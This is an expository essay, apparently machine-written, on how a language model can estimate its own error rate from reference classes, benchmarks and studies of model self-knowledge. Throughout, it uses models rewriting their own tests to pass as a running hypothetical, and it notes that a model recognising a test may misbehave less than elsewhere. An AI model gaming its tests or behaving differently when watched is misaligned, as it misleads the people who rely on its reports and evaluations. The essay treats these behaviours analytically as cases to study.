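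By Marušić's test, flattery is only partly up to a model. A model can keep trying to be impartial and still be swayed by knowing who the user is, so resolving to be fair doesn't entitle it to dismiss the flattery rate of models like it. But if it has access to a copy of itself that doesn't know who the user is, it can decide to consult the copy and accept its verdict, much as the gambler can ask casinos to turn him away. Models don't reliably do this. When GPT-4.1 had a tool for consulting a copy, it used the tool in 35% of cases when asked what it would have decided without knowing race and gender, but almost never when told only not to discriminate.

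### One run among many

A person who decides to quit smoking is the same person who will face the temptation. But thousands of copies of a model may be working on separate tasks at once. Each copy can decide whether to rewrite its own tests, but it doesn't control the others. So if a user asks "Do you ever rewrite tests?", a copy can't settle the question by deciding what it will do itself.

*Replies to Critics* (Moran, 2007) discusses a similar limit in people, who sometimes can't change an attitude just by thinking about its object and have to use external means, as a smoker might use aids to quit. They then have to find out what works, as they would with another person, and can't speak about their own attitude with the usual authority until they see the results. A run has even less authority over other runs, since it usually can't influence them at all.

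A model's decision in one run may still be evidence about its other runs. The training is the same, so if the model finds a good reason not to cheat in one run, it may well find it in others. But if it rewrites the tests in 20% of runs with the same prompt, it clearly doesn't make the same choice every time, so when it decides not to cheat in one run, it can't assume that run is typical.

Even within a single run, a model may have to keep to a decision for a long time. It may decide at the start of a task to leave the tests alone, then be tempted to change them hundreds of steps later, after many failed attempts at an honest fix. The early decision is then more like a smoker's promise to quit than a choice that takes effect immediately.

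Researchers can measure how well such resolutions predict behavior. Suppose that in 1,000 runs, 900 begin by stating that they won't rewrite the tests, and 110 of those do it anyway. Of the 100 runs that make no such statement, 90 rewrite the tests. The overall rate is still 20%, but it is about 12% among the runs that stated a resolution. A run that has stated one can therefore put its own chance of rewriting the tests at 12% instead of 20%, but not at zero. It should still keep the resolution, since a 12% failure rate is no reason to cheat. But if the user asks how likely it is to rewrite the tests, it should say about 12%.

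## Which models count as models like it

If researchers have graded 1,000 of a model's runs on the same task, the model can use its own failure rate. Most models have no such record and have to estimate their rate from other models' results, or from their own results on other tasks. The estimate then depends heavily on which results they use.

Suppose a user asks the new model for a minor official's birth date, and it answers from memory. Researchers might have these records, with invented figures:

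| Reference class | Wrong answers | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| All language models, factual questions | 2,000 of 10,000 | 20% |
| Its developer's models, factual questions | 150 of 1,000 | 15% |
| Its own version, factual questions | 10 of 100 | 10% |
| Its developer's models, birth dates from memory | 60 of 200 | 30% |
| Its developer's models, birth dates with web search | 8 of 200 | 4% |
| Its own version, birth dates from memory | 2 of 5 | 40% |

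The answer belongs to every class in the table except the one with web search, which it would join if the model looked up the date. So the model could give anything from 10% to 40% as its chance of error, and each figure would be an accurate error rate for a class the answer belongs to.

### The narrowest reliable class

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach advised people to use the narrowest class for which they have reliable statistics. Five birth dates are too few for a reliable statistic, so the new model would drop the 40%. Two fairly narrow classes remain: its own version on all factual questions (10%) and its developer's models on birth dates (30%). Neither contains the other, so his advice doesn't determine which to use. It also leaves open how many cases make a statistic reliable.

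The philosopher Alan Hájek's *The reference class problem is your problem too* argues that the problem arises for all the main accounts of probability, not only for those that define it as frequency. Some accounts do avoid it, but only by giving too little guidance to tell anyone what to expect. For example, if probability is a degree of belief and the only rule is that degrees of belief must be consistent with each other, the model may put its chance of failure at 10% or 40%.

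Hájek's solution is to treat every probability as conditional. The chance of error is 30% given that the question is about a birth date and 10% given that this version is answering, and the two figures are consistent. But he concedes that this doesn't settle which one to act on. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes a similar point about medicine. Calling a patient's risk a degree of belief doesn't help a doctor decide which facts about the patient should count.

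Statistics can help with part of that decision. A blog post from the University of Kent describes Edward Cheng's 2009 proposal that lawyers choose between classes using Akaike's Information Criterion, a score that falls when a set of rates fits the data better and rises with each extra rate, so lower is better. Take the 100 answers in which models missed 2 of 50 capitals and 18 of 50 birth dates. A single rate scores 102.1, while separate rates for capitals and birth dates score 86.1, so the distinction is worth making. Suppose someone then splits the capitals alphabetically, with one miss among 30 countries from A to M and one among 20 from N to Z. The score for the capitals rises from 18.8 to 20.7, so that split isn't worth making.

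*Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical tools can greatly reduce the problem for systems that make many predictions at once, though they can't solve it for any one prediction. If one class implies a 10% chance of error on each of a thousand answers and another implies 30%, researchers can check a sample of the answers to see which rate is closer, but they can't do that for a single answer, such as one birth date.

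### Combining the class with the model's own record

A model doesn't have to choose between a broad class and its own short record. It can treat the class as if it were a certain number of cases of its own, and add its real cases to them:

estimated failure rate = (class failures + own failures) / (class cases + own cases)

Suppose the class's 20% failure rate is given the weight of 40 tests, 8 of them failures. If the new model then fails 5 of 100 tests, its estimated failure rate is (8 + 5) / (40 + 100) = 9.3%. If it instead passes all of 10 tests, the estimate is 8 / (40 + 10) = 16%. This calculation starts from a beta distribution with parameters 8 and 32 and updates it by Bayes' rule.

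It may seem odd to count a class of 10,000 answers as only 40. But those answers came from other models, and another 10,000 of them would reveal little more about this one. What matters is how much models differ. If they nearly all fail about 20% of the time, the class rate is a very good guide to a new one, and a short record should hardly change it. If some fail 5% of the time and others 40%, the new model's own record soon becomes more informative. The table shows this for three amounts of variation, measured by the standard deviation of failure rates between models:

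| Variation between models | The class counts as | Estimate after 0 failures in 10 | Estimate after 5 failures in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percentage points | 400 cases | 19.5% | 17.0% |
| 6 percentage points | 40 cases | 16.0% | 9.3% |
| 12 percentage points | 10 cases | 10.0% | 6.4% |

A clean record in 10 tests justifies only a small exemption because it is easy to get by chance. A model that fails 20% of the time will pass 10 tests in a row about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107). If its developer runs ten such sets of tests, there is a 68% chance that at least one will be clean, and publishing only that one will make an ordinary model look perfect. If the class's 20% failure rate is given the weight of 40 cases, a model needs 40 straight passes to halve its estimated failure rate to 10%, and 760 to reduce it to 1%.

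The same approach helps with the two overlapping classes. The new model's version gets 10% of factual questions wrong and its developer's models get 15% wrong, so the version makes two thirds as many mistakes. If that ratio also held for birth dates, the 30% error rate on them would fall to 20%. It may not hold, since a model can improve at most things without improving at birth dates. Checking a few dozen of the new model's answers about birth dates would give a better estimate than assuming the ratio holds.

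### Facts that models see only once

A class of models is most useful when its members fail for the same reason, so it also helps to know why models make mistakes. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

They attribute such errors to *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict a huge collection of text. A model can learn spelling from patterns, but no pattern connects a person's name to a birthday. If the date isn't in the text, the model can't work it out, though it has learned that a date normally comes next.

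To make this precise, they compare producing true statements with the easier task of recognising them. Imagine a test made up half of true statements and half of random false ones. The model's own probabilities can do the sorting, by counting a statement as true if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible false statements. Kalai and colleagues prove that

error rate ≥ 2 × (share of statements sorted wrongly) − |V|/|E| − δ

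Here |V| is the number of valid statements and |E| the number of false ones. Each person has 364 wrong birthdays and one right one, so |V|/|E| is small. The last term, δ, measures a form of miscalibration that pretraining tends to remove. The factor of 2 arises because false statements make up only half of the sorting test, so a false statement that passes the threshold has weight 1/(2|E|) in the test, while the model produces it with probability at least 1/|E|. For facts that nobody could learn from the text, sorting is little better than chance, so nearly everything the model produces about them will be wrong.

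A simpler result applies to facts without a pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who showed that the share of things seen once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next one will be new. Many single mentions therefore suggest that many other birthdays are missing from the text. Capitals appear often, and models rarely get them wrong.

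The result applies to pretrained models, and later training can reduce the errors, most simply by teaching the model to say that it doesn't know. Errors also have causes other than rarity. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature* in May 2026, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out that models often invent references to books and articles, although most publications are mentioned in many places. They suspect that neural networks are a poor way of storing titles. Models have also miscounted letters because they process text in chunks of several characters. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 said that "DEEPSEEK" contains two or three Ds.

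A new model has good reason to treat birth dates and capitals separately when estimating its error rate, and to take older models' errors on birth dates seriously. If it learned from much the same text as they did, it has much the same gaps. Different models tend to get the same questions right.

### Models that guess and models that abstain

Kalai and colleagues also explain why later training hasn't removed more of these errors. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores better on average than admitting ignorance. They examined ten influential tests and found only one, WildBench, that gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even there, a fair response with factual errors could score higher than "I don't know". Developers who choose models by their scores will therefore tend to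 choose models that guess.

They show how much this matters with two OpenAI models and SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They ran the questions once as written, and once with an instruction to make a best guess when unsure:

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
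| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

On the plain questions, o4-mini was right slightly more often than GPT-5-mini but wrong nearly four times as often. Almost all of this difference disappeared when both models had to guess. GPT-5-mini was about as able to answer the questions as o4-mini, but left more of them unanswered when it had the option.

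A model applying one of these rates to itself has to check the rate's denominator. GPT-5-mini was wrong on 20.8% of the questions, but it answered only 36.8% of them, so 57% of its answers were wrong. For a similar model that has already decided to answer, the relevant class rate is 57%. If that model used 20.8% instead, it would be exempting itself from the higher rate by counting the questions GPT-5-mini declined.

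A model's failure rate also depends on how it answers. In another experiment, Kalai and colleagues had four models answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. GPT-5's wrong answers fell from about 44% of the questions to 14%, while its right answers fell only from 49% to 42%. So GPT-5 answering once and GPT-5 checking itself belong in different reference classes. The check lowers GPT-5's score on a test that counts only right answers.

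### Hallucination rates in late 2026

Published hallucination rates for recent models range from 2% to 92%, partly because they measure different things. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test of knowledge in fields such as law, health and software, divides the number of wrong answers by the number of questions the model answered wrongly, answered only in part or declined. This measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't know the right one. A model that answered 99 of 100 questions correctly and the last one wrongly would have a hallucination rate of 100%.

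OpenAI also publishes a hallucination rate of its own. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), the launch post for GPT-6 Astra first put it at 4.2% for that model and 12.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Within about three hours, OpenAI had changed these figures to 2% and 9.4%. The table uses the later ones:

| Model | AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | OpenAI's own rate |
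|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92% | 9.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 51% | 2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 63.6% | |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 72.6% | |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% (v1.1) | |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% (v1.1) | |

Astra does better than Sol on both tests, but its failure rate is 2% on one and 51% on the other, about 25 times as high. A copy of Astra given only the 2% figure would be very optimistic about its own reliability, and one given only the 51% figure might conclude that half of everything it said was false.

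Results for Anthropic's models show how misleading that second reading would be. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1 got 67.2% of the questions right, the best result at that time. It gave wrong answers to 72.6% of the rest, or about 24% of all the questions. The same calculation gives 22% for Claude Fable 5. The newer model got slightly more questions right but also guessed more, and the two effects cancelled out in the combined score.

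The Gemini figures come from a later version of the test with different questions, so they aren't strictly comparable with the others. But they show how far abstaining can lower the hallucination rate. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate of any model in the November 2026 results, though it was not among the top three for accuracy.

### Records of older models

Published records also go out of date, and this is unusually hard for a model to notice. A doctor who reads about doctors' error rates is reading about contemporaries, but developers collect most of a model's training text before the model exists, so what it learned there about "language models" describes its predecessors.

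Failure rates can change a lot in a year. When Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced its test in November 2025, all but three of the models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. By November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon's right answers exceeded its wrong ones by 54 percentage points, even though the testers had removed questions that had become too easy. A model whose training text ended in 2025 might believe that language models get most hard questions wrong.

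Old records can also be too favourable. If earlier models mostly answered single questions, they had few chances to abandon a task halfway or to rewrite a set of tests after hundreds of failed attempts. The absence of such failures from their record is not evidence of how often a new agent will commit them.

A model can allow for this by counting the old record as fewer cases. Suppose the record shows a 20% failure rate and would count as 40 cases if it covered models of the same generation. But it is two years old, and models have changed a lot since. If the model counts it as 10 cases instead, 5 failures in 100 tests give an estimate of 6.4% rather than 9.3%. Without any tests, the estimate stays at 20% however little the record counts, but the model should be less certain of it.

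### Mistaken identity

Even an up-to-date record is of little use to a model that looks up the wrong name. The geologist who read about Professor Z's terrible record without knowing that she was Professor Z had a similar problem. A model can't find its name by inspecting its internal workings. It learns the name from its instructions or its training, and its training text may include many conversations with other chatbots. Companies also build products on other developers' models under new names.

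A model that isn't sure which version it is can again average the versions' failure rates, weighted by how likely it is to be each one. If it is 70% confident that it is the new version, which fails 10% of the time, and 30% confident that it is the old one, which fails 30% of the time, its chance of error is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 30% = 16%. If it assumed that it was the new version, it would be exempting itself from the old version's failure rate because of its name.

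Sometimes the name on a record covers more than one model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with a fallback that can send questions flagged by its safety filters to another model, Claude Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that this happened in about 8% of tasks in its main set of tests. Those results are a fair guide for customers who use the fallback, since they will get the same mixture, but a poorer guide to Fable 5 itself, especially on the scientific questions that the filters often flag.

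*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 scored 93% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5 refused. When the testers counted those refusals as failures, the score fell to 56%. To judge how far to trust an answer it has just given, a model needs the share of its own answers that were right, and neither score gives that share for Fable 5.

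### From tests to ordinary use

Even if a model knows exactly which model it is, its test results may not apply to its present task. One instruction about guessing raised GPT-5-mini's wrong answers from 20.8% to 76.7% of the same questions. Kalai and colleagues note that real users rarely say how sure a model should be before it answers, so it is often unclear which of the two test conditions is closer to ordinary use.

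Test questions are also often harder than ordinary ones. When Artificial Analysis dropped the easiest questions from AA-Omniscience, most models' scores fell although the models hadn't changed. If users mostly ask easy questions, a model can correct for the difference by applying the rate for each type of question separately. In the earlier example, if users asked about capitals nine times as often as birth dates, the overall rate would fall from 20% to 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 36% = 7.2%. That figure is an average over users' questions, so it wouldn't justify an exemption for a birth date, where the rate would still be 36%.

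Correcting for the mix of questions works only if the failure rate for each type stays the same outside the test. Real questions may be vaguer than test questions, or contain false assumptions. The marking can also be wrong, as Kalai and colleagues point out, because many tests use language models as judges, which sometimes accept long answers that are incorrect. A model that recognises a test may also misbehave less in it than elsewhere, in which case its good record is evidence only about situations that look like tests.

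### When being newer is a relevant difference

The most natural excuse for a new model is that the known failure rates are for older models. This is often true, as it would have been for GPT-6 Astra and the 92% hallucination rate of GPT-5.6 Sol. But the same excuse was available for Claude Fable 5.1, whose hallucination rate turned out to be higher than Fable 5's.

A new model can be exempted from the failure rate of a class of models on the grounds that it is newer only if it is newer than the models in that class and there is evidence that this makes a difference to the kind of mistake in question. Being newer than some other model is not enough. Every model in the class was once the newest, and many would have been better than a predecessor, but together they still got 20 answers in 100 wrong.

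The record of earlier successors is one kind of evidence a new model can use to estimate its error rate. Suppose researchers compare 20 pairs of older and newer models on similar tests and find that the newer one makes, on average, three quarters as many mistakes. If its predecessor erred 20% of the time, a new model can then put its own chance of error at 15% before anyone has tested it. If that estimate is given the weight of 40 cases, 6 of them failures, and the model then passes 10 tests without a failure, its estimate falls to 6 / 50 = 12%. The 15% is itself a class rate, for models that have just replaced another, so using it isn't special pleading.

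The model can also cite a specific change that affects the cause of the errors. If older models miscounted letters because of how they split up text, and the new one can count them by running a short program, the older models' record on counting letters doesn't apply to it. If it can look up birth dates, it should use the failure rate for models that look them up. But if it learned from the same text as its predecessors, has no web search and guesses as readily as they did, being newer gives it no reason to trust its answer about an obscure official's birth date more than theirs.

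## Whether a model knows more about its own errors than an outsider does

People usually believe a friend who says she is only guessing, because she can notice her own hesitation and they can't. A model that claims an exemption because it can tell its answer is sound deserves the same kind of trust only if it has privileged access, meaning information about its own errors that an outside observer can't obtain as well.

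Suppose another model reads the new model's questions and answers and predicts which answers are wrong as accurately as the new model does. The new model can still exempt an answer about a capital city from the 20% failure rate of models like it, because capitals are easy, but the other model could make the same exemption from the same evidence. If the two disagree about an answer, the new model can't settle it by pointing out that it did the reasoning. If the new model does have privileged access to its own errors, an outsider who disregards its confidence is ignoring useful evidence.

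To test whether a model knows more about its own errors than an outsider does, researchers have to compare how well each predicts those errors on the same questions, not just show that the model is usually more confident when it is right.

### An early test with two models

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic made such a comparison in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), studying models with up to 52 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. They measured self-knowledge in two ways. For P(True), they showed a model one of its own answers and asked how likely it was to be true. For P(IK), where IK stands for "I know", they trained a model to predict from the question alone whether it would answer correctly.

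The largest model's P(IK), its estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, had an AUROC of 0.864 on trivia questions. The estimate also rose when the prompt included relevant information. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, it went from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame. But a model trained to make this estimate only on trivia did much worse on story completion, with an AUROC of 0.606.

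Kadavath and colleagues realised that P(IK) might only measure how hard a question is for everyone. To find out, they took two models of 12 billion parameters that had learned from different collections of text. They then looked at the trivia questions that only one of the two got right, which were 650 for model A and 826 for model B:

| | Questions only A got right | Questions only B got right |
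|---|---|---|
| A's average P(IK) | 46.3% | 40.8% |
| B's average P(IK) | 40.9% | 47.7% |

Each model was more confident on the questions that it alone could answer, but only by about six percentage points. Each model was also trained to predict the other's results. A and B predicted A's results equally well (both had an AUROC of 0.863), but B predicted its own results better than A did (0.872 against 0.846). This is weak evidence of privileged access.

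### Predicting another model's mistakes

Later researchers repeated the comparison with larger models and found that a model had no advantage in predicting its own correctness. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2026) trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, which come from different developers, to predict from the question alone whether Llama would answer it correctly. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. Llama was right about itself 77.6% of the time, and Qwen was right about Llama 78.2% of the time. The two were also about equally good at predicting whether Qwen would answer correctly.

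That tie is weaker evidence than it looks, because two predictors that had learned very little would also have tied. Llama gets about 78% of MMLU questions right, so always predicting a correct answer would have scored about as well as either model did.

The results were clearer when the predictors could see the answers. Qwen predicted both its own mistakes and Llama's better than Llama did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it gets 83.5% of MMLU questions right. Knowing the subject helped more than having written the answer when a model judged whether that answer was right.

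If self-knowledge adds so little, a single predictor should be able to learn from many models' mistakes at once. To test this, the researchers trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on the marked answers of eight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They compared it with eight separate predictors, each trained on one model's record. The combined predictor was more accurate by 2.22 percentage points on average, and its AUROC was higher by 0.041. The table gives the AUROC for four of the models it judged:

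| Model being judged | The model itself, when asked | Predictor trained on that model's record | Predictor trained on eight models' records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B | 0.584 | | 0.849 |
| Qwen3-8B | | 0.835 | 0.867 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.643 | 0.853 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.861 | 0.876 | 0.877 |

In the second row, Qwen3-8B judges itself, and it did this better after training on other models' mistakes as well as its own. The last two models weren't among the eight, so the combined predictor wasn't trained on their records, but it still did at least as well as predictors that were. However, Qwen3-32B's own confidence was almost as good, so not every model judges itself as poorly as Llama3-70B does.

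Xiao and colleagues also removed parts of the information to see what the predictor relied on. The question, the chosen answer and the wording around it all improved its predictions. Wording matters because "I believe the answer is 4" conveys less certainty than "4", and an outsider can read that hesitation as easily as the model can. In a version given only the question and the chosen answer, hiding the answering model's name lowered the AUROC only from 0.852 to 0.847. Most of what the predictor had learned therefore applied to models in general.

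When the combined predictor was moved from MMLU to trivia questions, it separated right answers from wrong ones as well as a predictor trained on trivia, but its average calibration error was 10.5 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for the trivia-trained predictor. Labeling 5% of the new data reduced the error to 3.1 points.

### Questions on which models disagree

A model may have private information about its own errors even when an outsider predicts them equally well. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) argues that the similarity between models can hide this information. Suppose Llama's internal state shows that it can answer a factual question correctly. Qwen can probably answer it too, so someone who can see Llama's internal state can predict Qwen's success without any information specific to Qwen.

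To separate the two, they used *probes*, small classifiers that read the numbers a model computes as it processes text. The test went like this:

1. They gave a question to a target model, such as Llama-3.1-8B, and to other models, and recorded all their internal states at the end of the question.
2. They trained one probe to predict from the target's own state whether it would answer correctly.
3. They trained other probes to predict the same thing from the other models' states.
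4. They compared the probes on all the questions, and then only on those where the target was right and the other model wrong, or the reverse.

On the full sets of questions, the target model's own internal state gave no consistent advantage. Gemma-2-9B seemed to have an advantage in predicting itself, but probably only because it represented the questions better. Its internal state was usually also the best outside source for predicting the other two models.

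The target and outside models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. On the remaining factual questions, the target's own state predicted its success better than the outside models' states did, in all nine combinations of three models and three question sets. In mathematics, the target's own state gave no advantage.

The factual advantage was about 5%, but this isn't five points of accuracy or AUROC. It is the share of the distance to a perfect score that the model's own state closed:

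share closed = (own AUROC − best outside AUROC) / (1 − best outside AUROC)

The table shows the difference in AUROC itself on the questions where models disagreed, from a version of the test that added a larger model, Qwen-3-32B:

| Target model | TriviaQA (facts) | HotpotQA (facts) | Mintaka (facts) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | +0.034 | +0.025 | +0.023 | −0.010 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.018 | +0.020 | +0.032 | −0.011 |
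| Qwen-2.5-7B | +0.015 | +0.015 | +0.016 | −0.004 |
| Qwen-3-32B | +0.022 | +0.015 | 0.000 | −0.009 |

Gemma's gain of 0.034 on TriviaQA closed 6.8% of the gap between the outside probe's score and a perfect score. The outside probe must therefore have scored about 0.50, no better than chance, and Gemma's own probe about 0.53. These figures are averages over the model's layers, the successive stages of its computation. Using the best layer instead raises the gain to 0.081, but Gemma's own probe still scores only about 0.56.

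An advantage of this size would justify only a small exemption. Suppose the chance of error is 20% given everything an outsider can see. The model also has a private signal that appears with 55% of right answers and 45% of wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.55). By Bayes' rule, the odds of error when the signal appears are (20/80) × (0.45/0.55), so the chance of error falls from 20% to 17%. The tested signal in the earlier example lowered it to 7.7%.

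The contrast between facts and mathematics makes sense. An outsider can't tell from a question whether a model has stored an official's birth date, because that depends on what the model happened to learn, but can mostly judge the difficulty of a mathematics problem from the problem itself. The advantage on facts also appeared only between a quarter and two fifths of the way through the models' layers, which fits the idea that it comes from retrieving a memory.

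But the probes read each model's state before it had written anything. A model that has worked through a proof may be better able to judge whether it went well, though much of the evidence for that judgment would be in its written working, which an outsider could also read.

The size of the models limits what these studies can show. Ashuach and colleagues mostly tested models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the largest model in either recent study had 72 billion. Frontier models may have more private information if they store more facts that other models lack, or less if they agree with each other more often. Outside researchers can't run the probe test on closed models because it requires access to their internal states. Binder and colleagues found a self-prediction advantage only on simple tasks.

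### What a model's internal state contains

A model's internal state may contain information that the model can't use, just as a patient's blood may show an infection that the patient can't feel. For example, the state may distinguish right answers from wrong ones without affecting the model's behavior or the confidence it reports when asked.

*LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) compares asking a model whether its answers are true with probing its internal state. For Mistral-7B-Instruct's answers to trivia questions, asking gave an AUROC of 0.74 and the probe gave 0.85. The difference was larger on mathematics problems, where asking gave 0.60 and the probe gave 0.92.

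The probe worked best when it read the state at the words that gave the answer, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". Earlier researchers had mostly used the end of the response, where the signal is weaker.

The researchers then had the model answer each question 30 times and used the probe to choose among the answers. This helped most with questions that the model usually got wrong but sometimes got right. For some kinds of error, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points. On these questions, the model's internal state distinguished the right answer from the wrong ones it gave more often.

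The probe learned to recognise right answers from many that researchers had marked. The model had no such training, so it would be an exaggeration to say that it knew which answers were right. When a probe trained on one type of task was tested on another, it also rarely outperformed the probabilities the model assigned to its own words. Orgad and colleagues didn't compare the probe with an outsider, so a high score doesn't establish privileged access. Xiao and colleagues' combined predictor reached an AUROC of 0.90 on trivia from the questions and answers alone, although the answers came from different models.

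A developer could still attach a probe to a model and show the model the probe's output. The model could then exempt an answer from the known failure rate based on the probe's record. But that evidence would come from a tested instrument, which the developer could read just as well as the model.

### What a model uses

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, researchers changed a model's confidence directly to test whether it acts on that confidence. They recorded Gemma 3 27B's internal states on questions where it was much more confident in its answer than in abstaining, and on questions where the difference was small. They subtracted one group's average state from the other's to get a direction that represented confidence, then pushed the model's state along that direction while it answered new questions.

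Gemma declined to answer 28.2% of the questions without any push, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. So researchers can read confidence from a model's state, and that confidence also affects what the model does.

But acting on confidence helps only if the confidence is accurate. Gemma got 53.7% of its answers right when it answered 93% of the questions, and only 59.2% when it answered a third of them. The researchers also looked in Gemma's internal state for any information about correctness, beyond its confidence, that influenced its decisions to abstain. They found none, so Gemma abstained when it was unsure even if its doubt was unwarranted.

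GPT-4o's output probabilities were a much better signal, with an AUROC of 0.90, but the model used them poorly. It got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer. When it could abstain, it declined 56.6% of them, but its accuracy on the rest rose only to 69.1%. If it had used the probabilities to choose which questions to answer, it would have got more than 80% of those right.

*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) tests the same skill with a delegation game. Each model saw how a teammate had done on similar questions, then chose whether to answer each new question itself or pass it to the teammate. To get as many right as possible as a team, the model had to compare its own chance of being right with the teammate's.

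Good self-knowledge can make a model and its teammate better together than either is alone. In the earlier example, the new model gets 72 of 78 answers right when the signal is present and 8 of 22 when it is absent. If its teammate gets 60% of any set of questions right, the model should keep the 78 and delegate the 22. Together they would get about 85 right, compared with 80 for the model alone and 60 for the teammate. A model that applied its class's 20% error rate to every question would never delegate, because it would always expect to do better than the teammate.

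Ackerman tested 17 models on four sets of questions. Only one, Claude Sonnet 3.5, raised the team's score above its better member's, by 5.4 percentage points on one set and 8.6 on another. Many models delegated more often on questions they had got wrong before, but after Ackerman removed the effect of visible clues such as topic and length, this relationship was never stronger than 0.3, where 1 would be perfect.

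The models often relied at least as much on the visible clues, and used some of them badly. Several delegated numerical questions more often, although they were better than average at them. They seemed to estimate how hard a question would look to a typical respondent, as an outsider with no record of their results might.

Some models were also reluctant to delegate, even to a teammate with a perfect record, so a weak result in the game doesn't prove that a model lacks a signal. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the experiments, says that GPT-4.1 kept too many questions and Grok-3 delegated too many. A model may be able to tell which answers are doubtful but misjudge how doubtful an answer should be before it seeks help.

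The study of confidence and abstention found a larger role for confidence, which for GPT-4o was about ten times as important as the question's difficulty or subject matter. The two results may not conflict, because abstaining doesn't require a model to judge a teammate, and the researchers measured difficulty differently. Both support the view that models use an internal signal. Ackerman found that newer models generally used this signal better, but the models tested date from 2024 and 2025.

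### What a model can report

Models often have to put their confidence into words, which loses some information. In the abstention study, the researchers also showed four models their own answers and asked how confident they were, on a scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the models' output probabilities did. But they still helped predict when each model would abstain, after controlling for those probabilities.

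A model's stated confidence therefore carries some information, but it is not a direct reading of the model's output probabilities. The correlation between the two was only about 0.3 to 0.4. Probes of Gemma's internal state could predict both, which suggests that each reflects part of a richer signal. An outsider who can see the output probabilities may know more about whether an answer is correct than the model can state.

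In a 2025 study, *Emergent introspective awareness in large language models*, Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether models can report their internal states. He inserted the pattern of activity for a chosen concept into Claude models' internal states and asked whether they noticed anything unusual. The best model detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials. Nothing in the prompt revealed the concept, so the model had some access to its own state, but in most trials it failed to report a change that Lindsey knew was there.

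Noticing an inserted concept also differs from noticing a mistake. A model produces a wrong birth date in much the same way as a right one, with nothing foreign added to its internal state. Ashuach and colleagues cite a finding by Cheang Seng Chi and colleagues that a model's internal state looks the same when it errs by retrieving a false association as when it recalls a fact correctly.

Models' explanations of their own choices can be unreliable too. When Ackerman's prompt didn't restrict Claude Opus 4.1 to a single letter, the model gave unprompted reasons for answering or delegating, which often contradicted each other and sometimes themselves. If a model defends an exemption with a fluent account of how it checked its memory, it may be repeating how such checks are usually described rather than reporting one it made.

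### Confident errors despite knowledge

Internal signals are least helpful when a model is sure of a wrong answer although it knows the right one. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, looked for such errors in three steps:

1. They asked a model the same question six times and kept only the questions it got right every time.
2. They asked those questions again with a different introduction, such as an ordinary request for help or an instruction to be accurate.
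3. When the model now gave a wrong answer, they checked whether its certainty was above the level that best separated its right answers from its wrong ones.

Llama-3.1-8B consistently answered that Greenland's national animal is the polar bear. When instructed to give truthful and "meticulously accurate" responses, it said the Arctic fox.

Depending on the model and the introduction, 3% to 14% of the answers to questions the model knew became wrong. The model was highly certain in 9% to 43% of these errors. Multiplying the highest figures gives about 6%, so confident errors of this kind probably affect no more than that share of the questions a model knows. Even if a model made no other errors when it was sure, putting its chance of error at 1% would be wrong.

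An earlier paper on these errors, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), found that they recurred on the same questions under different introductions far more often than chance would predict. The problem also got worse when developers trained models to follow instructions. In one test, about a fifth of errors had a certainty of at least 0.5 in the basic Mistral model and at least 0.9 in the instruction-trained version. Errors from a model with 27 billion parameters had at least as high a certainty as those from one with 9 billion.

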